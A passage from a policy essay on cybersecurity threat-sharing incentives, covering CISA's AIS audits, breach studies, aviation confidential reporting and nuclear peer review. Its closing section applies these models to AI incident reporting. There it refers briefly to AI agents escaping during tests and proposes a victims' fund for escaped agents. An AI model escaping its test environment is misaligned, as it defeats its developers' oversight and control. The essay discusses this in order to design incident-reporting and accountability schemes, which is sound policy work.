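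Companies can do better if they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose each promises to share until the other stops, and then never to share again. A company that cheats gets 5 once and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps its promise gets 4 every round. If *p* is the chance of another round, a company that keeps its promise can expect a total of 4/(1 − *p*), which is at least 5 when *p* is 20 percent or more. Companies in the same industry can usually expect to meet again.

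Oak may not know that Elm cheated, because Elm's silence could mean either that it withheld a report or that nobody attacked it. Two companies whose security chiefs talk every week might work out which it was, but an ISAC with hundreds of members would struggle.

Membership rules can help by letting only companies that contribute see the reports. Elm could then no longer receive without giving, and would have to choose between 4 and 0. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2015) suggested that informal networks could discourage free-riding by cutting out "takers". But a strict rule would also exclude a town waterworks that has nobody to investigate intrusions, and companies that have to contribute may send useless reports.

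A subsidy could make sharing the better choice for Elm whatever Oak does. If the government paid 2 for each investigation a company shared, Elm would get 6 by sharing when Oak shares, compared with 5 for doing nothing. When Oak does nothing, Elm would get 1 by sharing, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Any payment above 1 would have the same effect. The 2015 Sharing Act works a little like a subsidy because it lowers the legal cost of sharing.

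However, the payment has to reward sharing information rather than just joining an ISAC. One bill in Congress would have given companies a tax credit for the full cost of joining, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it never got a hearing. Under that bill, Elm could have joined, claimed the credit and shared nothing. The fee is probably not what stops a large company from sharing, because a later version of the same analysis put the total cost of sharing, including membership, at probably less than $100,000.

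Gordon and colleagues proposed a cleverer scheme, in which the sharing body would charge each company for its partner's actual losses and pay it a fixed sum in return. If everyone behaved well, the charge and the payment would cancel out on average, but a company that withheld a useful warning would pay for the damage. The scheme works in theory because the body is assumed to know the cost and likelihood of every breach. In practice, an ISAC seems unlikely to bill a bank such as JPMorgan Chase for a break-in at a rival.

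### What auditors found in the government's exchange

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) service lets participants receive information without sending any, which is the arrangement most likely to produce free-riding in the example. The figures below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
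|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Participation in AIS fell by 65 percent between 2020 and 2024, but the volume of information shared dropped and then almost recovered. Two participants account for most of the change in volume. A federal agency that had supplied about 9 million entries stopped in 2022 because of unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system to AIS, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. A private cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024 supplied 89 percent of that year's entries in the collection open to all participants, so the total could fall sharply again if it left.

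CISA reported that the volume of information shared rose by more than 162 percent between 2019 and 2020, but the DHS Office of Inspector General could not confirm this (*Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act*, 2022). CISA had shut down its reporting dashboard in 2018 for lack of staff and had to ask a contractor to query the system.

It is less clear why so many other participants left. The auditors put much of the blame on weak recruitment. The Record reported that CISA stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explanation, and that at least one major organisation learned of the service only through its own research. But poor promotion better explains a lack of new members than the loss of existing ones.

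Poor data may have discouraged some of them. The eight participants interviewed for the 2022 audit said that most entries lacked the context they needed to act. Some entries were false alarms, and a company that automatically blocks a harmless address might cut off its own supplier. CISA has since added a score that shows how far other sources support an entry.

Complaints continued after that change. In December 2025 the inspectors general of seven departments and agencies published the *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (IC OIG, 2025). The Commerce Department reported that many entries from AIS still lacked context or enough detail to tell whether they were current. A Treasury security team said that information from CISA had reached it weeks or months after the attackers were active. The Energy Department said some industry partners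 were tired of receiving so many indicators.

These problems are partly due to free-riding. DHS OIG (2020) had already urged CISA to improve quality by getting participants to share more. But some participants can't easily contribute. The 2022 audit found that smaller agencies and companies lacked the staff to put their reports into the format AIS requires. A subsidy or a shared analyst would help them more than a threat of expulsion.

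The Justice Department told the inspectors that some companies still worried about antitrust law and about how regulators would react if they cooperated with law enforcement, although the act had addressed some of these concerns ten years earlier. Senior prosecutors generally couldn't recall any criminal case in which information shared under the act had served as evidence, so at least on that point, companies seem more worried than they need to be.

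The inspectors general also judged that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024 and that agencies mostly sent information on time. The private participants who spoke to the DHS auditors in 2025 found AIS useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants the auditors approached gave any feedback, and those 10 were probably keener on AIS than the rest.

IT-ISAC accepts that few companies share directly through AIS, but points out that they now have many more ways to share with the government than in 2015. It also credits AIS with proving that automated exchange could work. Both points are fair, so a fall in AIS membership doesn't show that sharing fell overall.

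None of these audits measured whether the information prevented break-ins. Congressional auditors criticised the White House in GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) for launching eight initiatives on threat sharing without any measure of their results. The Office of the National Cyber Director agreed with the finding but rejected the recommendation. In December 2024 its officials said they were working on such measures for a later plan. Even a simple count of late warnings would be useful, since one organisation told the auditors that the FBI had briefed it on a threat about five months after the threat was identified.

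### Do companies that share suffer fewer breaches?

Studies that compare ISAC members' breaches with those of similar companies are hard to find. *The impact of information sharing legislation on cybersecurity industry* (Yang, Kwon and Lee, 2020) found that the effect of the 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act on companies varied with their size, but it studied economic impact rather than breaches.

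Health-ISAC's *We found in almost every case*, from the healthcare sector's information-sharing centre, makes a bolder claim in its full title, that the companies with data breaches were almost never members. This claim can't be judged without knowing what share of health companies are members. If only 5 percent were (an invented figure), about 95 of every 100 breached companies would be non-members even if membership made no difference.

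The article also describes membership as further evidence that a company is investing in protecting patients' data. Health-ISAC meant this as praise for its members, but it also describes a selection effect, in which companies that already invest in security are more likely to join.

The closest careful research is on health information exchanges, which hospitals use to share patients' records. Joining one could make a hospital less secure, because more people and computers can access its data. It could also make the hospital more secure if the exchange requires better security.

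Sunil Wattal and colleagues, in *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure*, followed more than 3,000 US hospitals from 2010 to 2015. They compared changes at hospitals that joined an information-sharing arrangement with changes at similar hospitals that didn't, and used a further statistical method to allow for hidden differences. They found that joining cut the likelihood of a breach by 35 percent. A summary of the paper on an author's website puts the reduction at 43 percent, or 1.7 percentage points, which implies a fall from roughly 4 percent to a little over 2 percent.

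*Assessing the impact of health information exchange on hospital data breach risk* (Choi, Chen and Tan, 2023) studied 4,936 hospitals from 2010 to 2017. It found that hospitals' rate of IT-related breaches was 0.672 percentage points higher three years after they began exchanging records.

The results may conflict less than they seem to. Choi and colleagues looked specifically at IT-related breaches and a longer-term effect, and covered two more years. A hospital could lose fewer paper files after joining and still become easier to hack. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to rely on either figure alone.

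Neither study is strong evidence about threat warnings, since sharing patients' records is very different from sharing attackers' network addresses. Wattal and colleagues' findings on how the safer hospitals improved are more useful. Hospitals adopted more security software after joining an exchange, and the benefit was larger in states with security laws for exchanges. Joining a group may therefore help most when the group or the law makes members raise their standards, which an ISAC that only sends out alerts doesn't do.

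### The IBM figures

When the FBI asks companies to report attacks, it cites IBM research on ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. According to The National Law Review, breaches took 16 fewer days to contain and cost about $1 million less, not counting any ransom, when victims involved law enforcement. But the share of victims who involved law enforcement fell from 53 percent in 2024 to 40 percent in 2025.

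In its 2024 report on the cost of data breaches, IBM put the average time to find and contain a ransomware breach at 281 days with law enforcement involved and 297 days without, a difference of only 16 days, or about 5 percent. IBM did not choose the roughly 600 organisations in the report at random, and only some of them were ransomware victims.

The saving of $1 million could appear even if the FBI had no effect. Suppose there are 100 well-prepared companies, whose breaches cost $4 million each, and 100 badly prepared ones, whose breaches cost $6 million each. Of the prepared companies, 75 call the FBI because their plan tells them to, while only 25 of the others call. Breaches then cost an average of $4.5 million for the companies that called and $5.5 million for those that didn't, a gap of $1 million, even though calling the FBI didn't change any company's costs.

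The figures could also understate how much calling the FBI helps, if companies call mainly when an attack is unusually bad. IBM's comparison can't show whether the figures overstate or understate the benefit.

The FBI tells companies that 63 percent of the victims who involved law enforcement avoided paying a ransom. That figure means little without the equivalent for victims who didn't involve law enforcement. Companies with good backups can refuse to pay, and they may also be more willing to contact the police because they have less to hide.

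Even so, the FBI probably helps some victims a lot. If the bureau already has the key that unlocks a company's files, one phone call could save the company weeks of work. The FBI could have tested the wider claim by starting a campaign such as Countershift in some field offices a few months before the others.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

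The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, tried to collect such reports itself in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake can report it to NASA. Its analysts may phone for more details. They then remove the names, add the report to a public database and warn the people who can fix the problem. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and sent the report within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty, unless the case involves a crime or an accident or the pilot has a recent record of violations.

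The system has collected about two million reports. It grew alongside other schemes in which airlines pool their flight data. The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, according to an industry and government estimate. Reporting probably contributed to the fall, as did better cockpit equipment and training. Every US airline worked within the same system, so there is no group of similar airlines without it to compare.

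Aviation also shows that having safety information doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that existing records contained more than 15,000 cases of airliners and helicopters coming close to each other there since October 2021. The FAA hadn't moved the helicopter route, even though this information was available.

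### Peer review at nuclear plants

The nuclear industry had a similar failure. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to send new instructions to other plants, but the warning didn't reach them. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

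Later that year the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, it sends a team that includes staff from other plants to inspect and grade each nuclear plant. The grades are confidential, but at an annual meeting the companies' chief executives hear how their plants compare. INPO also circulates lessons from equipment failures and near misses, which had not happened after the Davis-Besse incident.

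Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of every large reactor may also have to pay towards the damage from a serious accident at any other. The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. This is a rough real-world version of the charge that Gordon and colleagues proposed. If Elm also had to pay half of Oak's losses, a shared investigation would cost Elm 4 but save it 3 directly and another 2.5 by reducing its share of Oak's losses. Elm would then investigate even if Oak did nothing.

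Peer pressure still failed at times. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did not make the necessary changes. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment, and top executives left. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, treats the regulator as essential to INPO's influence, because managers knew that the NRC could act if they ignored their peers.

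The average US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. It is impossible to say how much of this drop was due to INPO, because every operator joined and the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident. But unlike AIS and the ISACs, nuclear peer review at least has an outcome that outsiders can track from year to year.

### What the AI forums have and lack

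| | Aviation reporting | Nuclear peer review | AI security forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for those who report | The FAA waives penalties for many honest mistakes | Findings stay confidential, but the NRC can still punish violations | The 2015 Sharing Act protects the sharing of a threat, but not the conduct behind an incident |
| Trusted third party | NASA | INPO | ISACs for attacks and the Frontier Model Forum for its members; nobody equivalent for most AI incidents |
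| Shared losses | Mostly through public fear of flying | Required by law, with a mutual insurer as well | Mostly through damage to the industry's reputation |
| Regulator behind it | FAA | NRC | No federal AI regulator; narrower laws in California and the EU |
| Public measure of results | Accidents | Shutdowns and other plant data | No agreed measure |

The Super Intelligence Force risks repeating the FAA's mistake of 1975, because it wants developers to report incidents while one of its leaders also runs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating some of those developers. Developers might report more frankly to a body that couldn't punish anyone and could pass on the lessons without naming the developer.

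CAISI is the most obvious candidate, since it has technical staff and no power to fine anyone. But it can't promise to waive penalties, and the FAA's promise to do so is what made NASA's role attractive to pilots. Congress or the agencies with enforcement powers would have to make that promise. They should probably copy the FAA's exceptions too, so that a developer can't escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it.

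The aviation system also lets pilots write to NASA without asking their airline. The AI forums mostly lack a similar channel for companies' staff. Such a channel would catch incidents that a company had failed to notice or preferred not to report.

Getting AI developers to share losses would be harder. Nuclear operators accepted shared losses partly because they rarely compete for the same customers, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete fiercely. Congress could require AI developers to pay into a common fund for victims of escaped agents, and charge more to those that failed an independent inspection. Careful developers would object to paying for careless ones, but the shared cost would also give them a reason to warn and inspect their rivals.

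The comparison with aviation safety reporting works badly for ordinary hacking because criminals, unlike physical hazards such as mountains, change their methods when defenders publish them. Lessons about attacks therefore go out of date faster and are riskier to share widely. Escapes by AI agents during tests are more like aviation's near misses, because there is often no outside attacker. Once the developer has closed the hole, it can usually explain what went wrong to other developers without helping criminals.
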